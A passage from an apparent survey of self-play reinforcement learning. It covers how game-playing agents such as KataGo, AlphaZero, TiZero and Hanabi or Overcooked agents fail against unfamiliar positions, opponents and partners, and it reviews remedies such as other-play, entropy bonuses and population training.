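Late in a game of Go, the remaining fights are often in small, separate areas, and a computer can sometimes calculate exactly what each one is worth. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo's moves with those of an exact solver that does this. Their hardest test was a set of 22 composed problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a tiny mistake can lose the game.

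They also used versions of the same problems with clearer borders between the areas, and two larger sets. One came from games that the solver played perfectly, starting from some of the redrawn problems. The other came from parts of a single problem. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo's strong network chose an optimal move:

| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
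|---|---|---|---|
| Composed problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Same problems, redrawn | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| From parts of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one position, KataGo settled on a winning move after 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. It had rated both winning and losing moves as good, so small changes in its estimates determined which one it chose. In another position, only one move won, but after 25,600 visits KataGo was spending nearly all its search on a different move.

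KataGo also played whole endgames against the solver, using 500 visits per move. It kept the win in 90.8% of games from the perfect-game set and in all games from the largest set. It made some of its mistakes in simple endgames, particularly those with long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a straightforward capture worth slightly less than the best move.

Much of the drop in performance on the composed problems may be due to their difficulty rather than their strangeness. Each has only one or two winning moves, while many positions in the larger sets have between four and ten. The redrawn problems make a fairer comparison, since they look different but have the same endgame values. KataGo's scores on the two versions differed by less than one problem out of 22. The change in appearance made little difference, although both versions might be equally unfamiliar to KataGo.

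A better control would use endgames from KataGo's own training games, keeping only those with a half-point margin and one or two winning moves. If KataGo did just as badly on these, unfamiliar shapes could not be the main cause. KataGo might instead have learned little about half-point mistakes, because they change the winner only in very close games.

### Leaving the usual path in small games

In smaller games, researchers can compare an agent's play in its own games with its play elsewhere. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. Exact solvers exist for both games at the board sizes they used.

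Besides the standard agent, the researchers trained one that also learned from the solver's best moves in positions from its training games. They tested both in their own full games and in positions reached by random moves:

| Agent and game | Optimal moves in own games | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Standard, Chomp 9×10 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
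| Standard, Chomp 10×11 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Solver-taught, Connect Four | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Solver-taught, Chomp 9×10 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Solver-taught, Chomp 10×11 | 100% | 82.9% |

Performance was lower on the random positions in five of the six comparisons. Each comparison included only 34 to 56 random positions, so the true value behind the 58.9% could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 71%.

In the last row, the agent made no mistakes in 60 full games but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it may have become brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. An opponent might not be able to exploit these errors, because it would first have to reach such a position while the agent plays its usual moves.

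Random positions could also be harder, for example because fewer of the legal moves are good. A simple control is to calculate how often a random move would be optimal in each set. If that figure is the same for both sets, the number of good moves cannot explain the gap.

### Playing from far behind

AlphaZero-style programs tend to play poorly when they are far behind. Their training rewards every win equally, whatever the margin, so all moves in a nearly lost position get about the same low value. Suppose the best move has a 1% chance of winning and a poor one has 0.5%. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, their values are −0.98 and −0.99, and ordinary errors in the network's estimates can easily rank the poor move higher.

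AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol in 2016 is a well-known example. Lee played an unexpected move that turned the game around, and AlphaGo then played several moves that plainly made its position worse.

Unfamiliarity may also contribute. Two equally strong copies seldom produce a lopsided game early on, and a program that resigns its lost training games sees few moves from such positions. Changing the komi in Go can separate the causes, because it changes who is winning but not the position on the board. If a program plays sensibly once extra points make the game even, it could already handle the position and played badly because good moves gained it nothing. If it still plays badly, the position itself is probably the problem.

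A program can still play well when it is behind. KataGo gives some weight to the score as well as to winning, and it won one of its handicap games against Shin Jin-seo despite starting well behind.

### Constructed chess positions

In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose devised a chess position that gives Black a large advantage in pieces but leaves them awkwardly placed. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), an experienced human playing White can easily draw, while powerful chess programs rate Black as clearly better. The ease of the draw for humans suggests that the position is difficult only for programs.

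*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested this more directly with 53 puzzles, including Penrose positions and fortresses, in which a weaker side can hold out indefinitely. A version of AlphaZero with a shortened training schedule solved 3.64% of them, using a million visits per position. After training on games that began from the puzzles, without being shown the solutions, AlphaZero solved 96.23%.

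AlphaZero might have memorised the positions, so the researchers also split the puzzles at random, trained it on one part and tested it on the other. It solved 88.24% of the puzzles it had not trained on. But when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, the result was only 11.76%. Its learning carried over to similar positions but not much further.

This is strong evidence that the original failures came mostly from unfamiliarity, because the same algorithm could play these positions well once they appeared in its training games. Results on a second set, made up of long puzzles, were less clear-cut. Starting training games from those puzzles raised AlphaZero's score from 11.76% to 76.47%. The score reached 88.23% when training also included positions from partway through the solutions, and 94.11% with more random moves in training. AlphaZero's failures on these puzzles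 came from unfamiliarity and also from difficulty discovering long sequences of correct moves.

People had collected both sets precisely because they defeat computers. The 3.64% therefore says little about how AlphaZero plays unusual positions in general.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a wider range. They trained a transformer to predict the best move without search, using positions from human games that the chess engine Stockfish had labelled. From the original 528 million positions, they removed about 2.5 million that can arise only when a pawn turns into another piece, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the model on these and other unfamiliar positions:

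| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions with shuffled pieces | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Kings plus many white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model almost always followed the rules, even on boards unlike any it had trained on. The quality of its moves fell much more, though not equally in every case. The two sets of puzzles are the fairest comparison, because every puzzle requires the player to find the one good move at nearly every step. In that comparison, the model's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

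The lower rows are harder to interpret. Several opening moves may be about equally good, so choosing a different one from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake. In the last row, White has up to four rooks and fifteen knights against a lone king, so many moves that Stockfish didn't choose probably also win. Checking whether each move keeps the win would show how much worse the model had really become.

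Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play full games. In normal chess it finished third in a six-player tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, it finished fifth against the same versions. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and Black wins by capturing them all, it came last against an engine built for chess variants, though it won 107 of 500 games.

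On the chess site Lichess, the gap between normal chess and Chess960 was much smaller. The model was rated higher than 48.5% of players in normal chess, 42.9% in Chess960 and 8.4% in Horde. The researchers suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings, which are no use in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for moves in the same way in both games. A change that makes an agent play worse may therefore barely affect its ranking if its opponents also play worse. Because the model learned from labelled human games and doesn't search, these results show how a chess network plays in unfamiliar positions, but not how self-play training would have changed the results.

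### Searching for TiZero's weak positions

TiZero learned to play Google Research Football, a simulated football game between two teams of eleven, through 45 days of large-scale training that combined self-play with a hand-designed series of situations. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced MADRID, a method for finding situations that TiZero plays badly.

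MADRID changes where the ball and the players start, and leaves the opposing team's strategy alone. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and looks for a bad starting position for TiZero with the ball in each one. To judge a position, it compares TiZero with a reference team, using

$$\text{regret} = V(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $\pi_R$ is the reference team. $V$ is the average result over four short games, where a game counts as 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second scores and 0 if neither does. A positive regret means the reference team did better against TiZero than TiZero did against itself from the same starting position. MADRID repeatedly picks a saved position, moves every player slightly at random, and keeps the new position if its regret is higher. It ran this search with 51 reference teams: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs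 supplied with the game.

TiZero outperformed all the reference teams from completely random starting positions. Random placements can look nothing like a normal match, so TiZero kept its advantage under a large shift. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, the supposedly weaker reference team did better. The reference team scored within 128 steps about 70% of the time, whereas a full game lasts 3,000 steps.

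Some of TiZero's mistakes were basic. It passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles when a reference team would first move to a better position.

The reference teams are a useful control for difficulty, because a situation that a weaker team can handle isn't too hard for a competent player. But a weaker team's success doesn't show that TiZero never encountered the situation in training. Most of the reference teams were earlier versions of TiZero, so it may have once handled the situation and later lost the ability. Counting similar situations in its training games and testing its saved versions in order would help distinguish lack of exposure from forgetting.

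MADRID's search could also exaggerate the failures. Shots in this game depend partly on luck, and MADRID keeps the positions with the worst results over just four games. If a team had a 30% chance of scoring from each position, it would score in all four games from about eight of every thousand positions tried. Replaying the saved positions many more times would separate real weaknesses from lucky results.

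### Competitive overfitting

An agent can also get worse against opponents it didn't train with while its self-play results still look good. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) built a game in which two agents move around a 10×10 grid, claiming squares and locking some of them permanently. The agent holding more squares after 250 steps wins. The agents learned by playing each other, and Singh periodically tested one of them against an opponent that moved at random.

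The agent beat the random opponent 73.5% of the time after 8,000 games, but only 21.6% of the time after 12,000. Its results against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout because both agents were changing together. Singh calls this competitive overfitting because the agents specialised against each other and lost the ability to play well against anyone else.

Difficulty can't explain this failure, because the trained agent would have done better by moving at random, which wins about half the games against another random player. But the agent may have become worse at the game rather than too specialised. Playing the 12,000-game version against the 8,000-game version would help distinguish these explanations. If the later version won, it had become stronger against one kind of opponent and weaker against another, but if it lost, continued training had probably damaged its play more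 generally.

To remedy the collapse, Singh replaced the partner with a random player in 20% of training games. Across ten training runs, the agents then beat the random player 77.1% of the time on average, though individual runs ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. The original collapse came from a single run, so it is unclear how often it happens. The agents had also practised against the kind of opponent used in the test, which makes their success less surprising. Testing them against an opponent missing from training would show whether they had learned to play more generally.

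Another card-game experiment, Ananda Kumar's *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), comes closer to that test. It trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, which involves hidden cards and a lot of luck. Under one training recipe, agents faced opponents from a fixed pool, rather than saved copies of themselves, at least 40% of the time. These agents outperformed those from the other recipes against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. The language models had not been in the training pool, so the benefit extended beyond the opponents used in training.

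However, agents trained with this mixed-opponent recipe ranked 17.7th on average in a playoff among the 20 best trained agents. Practice against outsiders apparently left them less prepared for strong agents trained mostly against their own copies. Ananda Kumar changed only the mix of opponents from the baseline, which makes the trade-off easier to attribute to that choice.

### Human players against video-game agents

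People found odd ways to beat self-play agents before researchers trained exploiters to do it. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained an agent for a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. After two weeks of playing old copies of itself, the agent came out ahead against all ten highly ranked players it faced at tournaments, with 65 knockouts to their 36. It had a large advantage in reaction time, at 33 milliseconds compared with more than 200 for a human.

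One player discovered that the agent would not attack an opponent crouching at the edge of the stage, and would eventually fall off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspected that old copies of the agent had never used such a poor tactic, so it had never learned to respond. A crouching opponent poses little difficulty in itself. Researchers could test whether unfamiliarity was the cause by adding some crouching opponents to training and changing nothing else.

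The team also trained six networks against each other, each playing a different character, and the strange behaviour did not appear. Agents that later trained against these six didn't find a similar trick either. These results support the explanation, but the new set-up changed the characters as well as the variety of opponents, and there may have been a trick that the agents didn't find.

OpenAI Five faced a much larger public test in April 2019, when OpenAI let anyone play against it online. According to Berner and colleagues, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 of the 3,193 teams. It could clearly beat teams with a wide variety of styles. We can't tell from the losses alone whether the winning teams had found a blind spot or simply played well. A team that had found a blind spot should be able to win repeatedly with one plan, even one that would fail against good human players.

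AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned first from human games and then by playing in a league of agents. In January 2019 the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz beat a version of it in a live match, after losing five games to earlier versions. He repeatedly threatened its base with a few units carried by a flying transport. AlphaStar kept sending much of its army back to defend, which gave him time to build a stronger force. Human players routinely handle such raids by leaving a few suitable defenders behind. But the version he beat had a more restricted view of the map than the earlier ones and had trained for less time. Repeating the same raids against the earlier versions would have shown whether MaNa had found a lasting weakness or had just met a weaker agent.

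## Unfamiliar partners and games with more than two sides

The agents described so far mostly faced opponents, and in a two-player zero-sum game an exact equilibrium strategy would be safe against all of them. That guarantee does not extend to games where the players share a goal, as in a cooperative card game, or where three or more sides have partly overlapping interests. In these games an agent can reach an exact equilibrium with copies of itself and still fail with players it did not train with.

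### Why separately trained agents can fail together

MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, lists two other convenient properties of two-player zero-sum games. All equilibria give a player the same average result, and two players who pick strategies from different equilibria are still in equilibrium. Other games can lack both properties. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who keeps left could collide with an oncoming driver who keeps right.

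The smallest example is a game in which two players each choose $a$ or $b$. Both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & a & b \\ \hline a & 1,1 & 0,0 \\ b & 0,0 & 1,1 \end{array}$$

Suppose an agent learns this game by self-play and currently plays $a$ with probability $p$. Against its copy, $a$ earns $p$ on average and $b$ earns $1-p$. If $p$ is even slightly above a half, $a$ earns more, so training raises $p$ until the agent always plays $a$. The agent ends up always playing $b$ if $p$ starts slightly below a half, so which action it learns depends on chance early in training.

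An agent from a run that settled on $a$ scores 1 in every game with its own copy, and so does an agent from a run that settled on $b$. When these two agents are paired with each other, they score 0 in every game. If half of all runs settle on each choice, randomly paired agents average 0.5, the same as if each agent chose by tossing a coin.

Here both agents correctly learned what works with their training partner, and more self-play would only confirm it. In KataGo's trouble with rings, by contrast, the network's evaluations were wrong. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) add in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that cooperative self-play loses its main source of variety. In a zero-sum game, each side gains by finding a weakness in the other, so the games keep reaching new situations. Once two cooperating copies agree on how to play, neither gains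 by trying anything else.

### When self-play still carries a guarantee

A third player can break the guarantee even when the payoffs always add up to zero. MacQueen and Wright give an example in which player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other. A successful attack takes one point from its target. An attack on player 0 succeeds if player 0 is relaxing. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out, but if one of them attacks player 0 instead, the other's attack succeeds.

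If player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, everyone scores 0. If player 1 turns on player 0 instead, player 1 takes a point from player 0 but loses one to player 2. Player 0 gains nothing by defending. Nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, so this is an equilibrium. But if players 1 and 2 both turn on player 0, player 0 loses two points.

MacQueen and Wright call this possible loss the strategy's vulnerability:

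$$\text{Vul}_i(s) = u_i(s) - \min_{s'_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s'_{-i})$$

The first term is player $i$'s result with the other players' training strategies, and the second is its result when they all switch to whatever hurts it most. The main theorem limits this loss in games that nearly split into separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players. With $n$ players,

$$\text{Vul}_i(s) \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

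Here $\delta$ is the largest error in any player's payoff when the pairwise games replace the real one, and $\gamma$ is the most a player could gain by changing strategy in a single pairwise game. The bound works because, in a game that splits this way, each of the other players can hurt player $i$ only through its own pairwise game, and by at most $\gamma$, so they get no extra benefit from coordinating. In the attacking game, $\delta$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 1 for the equilibrium above, so the bound is 2, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

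The split also removes a subtler problem, which is that with several players, many self-play algorithms converge to behaviour that depends on a shared signal, such as the history of their training games. MacQueen and Wright compare the signal to traffic lights. Two drivers at a crossing with lights might each go half the time and never collide. If they could no longer see the lights and each still went half the time, at random, they would enter the crossing together a quarter of the time. In a game made up entirely of pairwise zero-sum games, the players' average strategies form an equilibrium even without the signal.

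To see whether any real game comes close, MacQueen and Wright used a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. They ran self-play 900 times from different starting points. For the resulting strategies, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.004, which limits the loss to about 0.026. This bound was on average 2.5 times the worst loss they measured. It is weaker than the two-player guarantee because it covers only opponents who also learned by this kind of self-play. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold 'em has a similar structure, which would explain why self-play programs have beaten professionals at it.

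The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the matching game. The players' payoffs add up to 2 when they match and 0 when they don't, so any zero-sum (or constant-sum) replacement must get at least one player's payoff wrong by at least 0.5. The bound is then at least 1, which is the most the players could lose.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is the standard test of this problem. It is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The team tries to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25, and three mistakes end the game.

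Players who share a code can use a hint to convey much more than its literal meaning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method and tested them in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. One agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

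Other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Their example is a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy, but two separately trained agents match only about one time in nine. They would score much higher on average if both pulled the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can single out.

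Other-play finds that lever by training the agent with a relabelled copy of itself:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\,\right]$$

Here $J$ is the team's average score and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. In Hanabi, $\phi$ shuffles the colours separately for each player. A code in which "blue" means "discard" then fails during training, because the partner may see those cards as red.

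Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. An extra training task, predicting whether each of the agent's own cards was playable, raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. The teams averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so good cross-play scores don't guarantee good results with people.

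Shuffling the colour labels does not remove every private code. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are labelled. Developers also have to know a game's symmetries before they can use other-play.

Off-belief learning goes further and removes codes of every kind. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy, at first a random one, had chosen them, so it learns only the literal content of a hint. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), the basic version scored 20.52 with its own copies in three-player Hanabi and 20.41 in cross-play. Other-play scored 23.98 and 17.36, so giving up codes lowered scores with copies by about three points and raised scores with strangers by about the same amount. Later levels of the method interpret moves as if the previous level had made them, which restores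 some useful signals that separate runs can share.

### More randomness in training

A much simpler change later worked better. Policy-gradient training usually includes a small bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised this bonus in otherwise ordinary self-play, then removed the randomness after training by always taking the most probable action. The 2020 agents in the table differed in network design as well as in their random starting points, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

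| Training method | Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 2020 | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play with extra task, 2020 | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Self-play, small entropy bonus, 2025 | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Self-play, large entropy bonus, 2025 | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Self-play, small entropy bonus, 2025 | 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| Self-play, large entropy bonus, 2025 | 5 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

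A three-action game shows how the bonus works. Both players score 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Ordinary self-play settles on the first or second action, so separately trained agents average 0 when paired. With a large enough bonus, the partner keeps mixing the first two actions about equally, so either one averages close to 0 and the third action looks best in every run.

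Forkel and colleagues proved that, with a large enough bonus, idealised training always reaches the same policy wherever it starts, and that this policy doesn't depend on arbitrary labels. That policy may still be poor. Suppose Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, scoring 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play produces a code that uses the light, but half the runs produce the opposite code.

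When showing the animal loses 3 points, agents trained with a large bonus learn the best solution available to strangers, which is to show it and score 7. When showing it loses 8 points, that solution still scores 2. But during training Bob acts randomly enough to sometimes guess wrong even after seeing the animal, so Alice scores better by bailing out and learns to do that instead. The same thing seems to happen in Yokai, a cooperative memory game, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only once the bonus was too large for the agents to play effectively.

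Nearly all of these cross-play scores come from a single program run several times with different random seeds. Agents from two teams that each wrote their own version might be less compatible. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this by varying the details of other-play in Yokai. They kept the 11 versions that played competently and trained eight agents with each. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This result supports the usual single-program test, but only for one method in one game. All the agents also used the same learning rule, which human partners don't.

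### Staying close to human play

Human partners already have conventions, and an agent has to learn them or manage without them. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human-like Hanabi partners from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games played on hanab.live, where players share a large set of conventions.

They first trained a network to imitate the human moves. Imitation alone had its usual trouble with unfamiliar situations, and the two three-player imitators scored zero in 76% and 66% of games with their own copies. The researchers then improved the networks by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitator:

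$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi\right)$$

The last term grows when the new policy $\pi$ gives a low probability to moves that the imitator often makes, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. After this training, zero scores fell to 0.3% of games or less. The two-player networks still chose the same move as a human 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points below the imitators. Without the penalty, self-play that started from the imitator produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

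Dizdarević and colleagues then tested other agents with these partners. Methods that needed human data could use only 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Training with an imitator as partner | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
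| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Human-like partners with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning did best with two players despite using no human games. An agent that takes hints literally apparently fits in fairly well with human players, though it scores a little less than a partner who knows their conventions. More human data helped a lot. Training with an imitator as partner scored 19.41 with the small dataset and 22.59 with the full one.

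Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many self-play agents, including copies saved early in their training to represent less skilled partners. In this test, the agent practised with 144 saved copies from 36 runs. It scored better than self-play, but each run had developed its own code, and practising with those codes is a poor way to learn the one people use. The scores were also measured with imitation partners rather than people. The self-play result comes from a single training run, and nothing indicates that it used the large entropy bonus that worked well in cross-play.

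Diplomacy involves both conventions and more than two sides. Seven powers compete for control of Europe, and each usually needs temporary allies to make progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA, without human games, to play the version in which players can't send messages. On a two-player variant, DORA was superhuman. On the full game, the same approach produced an agent that did well among its own copies but, as MacQueen and Wright note, poorly among human-like players. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria.

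Because the learning method was largely the same in both versions, weak training is an unlikely explanation for the failure, although the seven-player game is also much larger. In 2022 Bakhtin and others added a penalty for departing from human play, much like the one used in Hanabi. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, averaged higher scores than every human who played more than two games.

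### Unfamiliar kitchens and cooks

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many dishes as they can. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version to test self-play agents with human-like partners. The agents did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with such a model. A study with real people found a weaker version of the same pattern.

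In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so they have little need for a secret code. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that most failures came from unfamiliar situations instead. In their tests, leaving plates on several counters made an agent released by Carroll and colleagues stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

To test this, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play that began from situations recorded when different agents were paired. The agents never trained with each other, so they couldn't agree on conventions directly. The table gives the average points per game:

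| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens there was nothing to fix. In the other three, cross-play improved a great deal, so poor coverage had caused much of the failure. But the recorded situations came from the same ten agents later used as test partners, and a different partner might create situations that none of them did.

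A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, where two cooks have to move around a loop and get in each other's way if they go in opposite directions. The choice of direction is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on, and familiarity with the situation isn't enough to settle which way to go.

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where conventions matter more. In one, only the first cook can see which dish to make, and wrong dishes lose points. The first cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with their copies and −55 in cross-play. Training from varied starting situations raised the cross-play score only to −17. Other-play reached 4 and fictitious co-play 46, but fictitious co-play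 scored only 64 with its own copies. Wider coverage can prepare an agent to act when an ingredient is on the counter, but the agent still won't know what an unfamiliar partner means by putting it there.

### Training in many environments

Fictitious co-play varies the partners but normally keeps the same environment. Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent only with its own copy, but in a different layout each time. In their simplest test, two players must each reach a different one of two target squares. Self-play agents learned fixed rules like "red goes up, blue goes down", which fail with a partner who learned the opposite. Agents trained with fictitious co-play learned to adjust to their partners, but failed when the targets moved.

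The agent trained in varied layouts did well with new partners on the original layout, although it had never trained there. Its average reward was 0.931, compared with 0.955 for perfect coordination. A rule like "red goes up" is useless when the nearest target may be in any direction, so an agent training in varied layouts gets more reward if it watches what its partner does. For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that can make about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. In a study with human partners, agents trained in these varied kitchens outperformed those trained with varied partners in a single kitchen.

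Varying the environment doesn't remove every convention, because a rule like "meet at the upper target" works in any layout with an upper target. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found this kind of problem in a task where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with their own copies in many layouts handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. When both the goal positions and the partners were new, these agents earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

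To get both kinds of variety, Zhang and colleagues first trained six agents separately, each by self-play in many layouts. They then trained a new agent with all six and with copies of them saved earlier in training. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's moves. In two Overcooked kitchens, 73 people scored significantly higher with this agent than with any of five alternatives. Four of the alternatives had trained in the test kitchens, which the new agent had never seen.

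The agent also learned to judge its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but with a poorly trained partner it used a different pot so that it could finish at least one soup without much help. The original six agents still went different ways around Coordination Ring, so training in varied kitchens had not removed that convention. The new agent could cope because it had practised with partners who went each way.

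### Self-taught drivers in human traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy entirely by self-play, without human data, although driving looks like an especially bad case for the method because it involves many participants and depends on conventions. After 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, the policy achieved the best results to date on three benchmarks, including tests built from recordings of real traffic with human drivers. In the researchers' own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

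This is strong evidence that agents don't always need human data to work among people. One likely reason for the success is that the training traffic was varied, even though a single network controlled all the road users. They differed in size and in how they moved, from trucks to cyclists and pedestrians. The researchers also randomised the rewards, so some drivers cared more than others about things like comfort or staying in the middle of the lane. The network received these settings as input and learned to drive in each style. A driver that relied on everyone else behaving exactly as it did would have crashed in training. The method resembles fictitious co-play, but with one adjustable network instead of many saved agents.

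The roads also supply many of the conventions. A map shows which way each lane runs, and traffic lights show whose turn it is, even to drivers who have never met. Agents trained by self-play therefore had fewer arbitrary choices to make than in Hanabi, where a hint can mean almost anything. Collisions are also bad for everyone, whatever their habits, which favours caution around strangers, much as the 0.9 lever is the sensible choice for people who can't agree on another.

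Human data may still help with driving conventions that the road itself doesn't settle, such as who gives way on a narrow street. Dizdarević and colleagues cite Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), who found that keeping self-play drivers close to human data made them more compatible with people. Tests based on recordings measure this compatibility only in part, because the other cars usually follow their recorded paths or simple rules. A recorded driver can't react to the agent by hesitating, waving it through or misreading what it is about to do.

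## Training against a population of opponents

The self-taught drivers coped with human traffic partly because a single network had practised many styles of driving. Training against varied opponents is also the usual way to fill the gaps that self-play leaves in competitive games. An agent trains against a population instead of only its current copy. The population may include its own past versions and agents trained specifically to beat it. Methods differ in where these opponents come from and how often each one plays.

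### Pools of past copies

Saved copies of the agent are the easiest population to assemble, because training produces them anyway. OpenAI Five played older versions of itself in a fifth of its games. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024), a simulated robot played every game against a pool of frozen opponents. The pool gained a new copy of the agent every 1,000 episodes. Once it held 25, each new copy replaced a random member, so any given copy had about an even chance of lasting another 17,000 episodes. Opponents therefore left the pool at varying ages, whereas a sliding window would have dropped each one at the same age.

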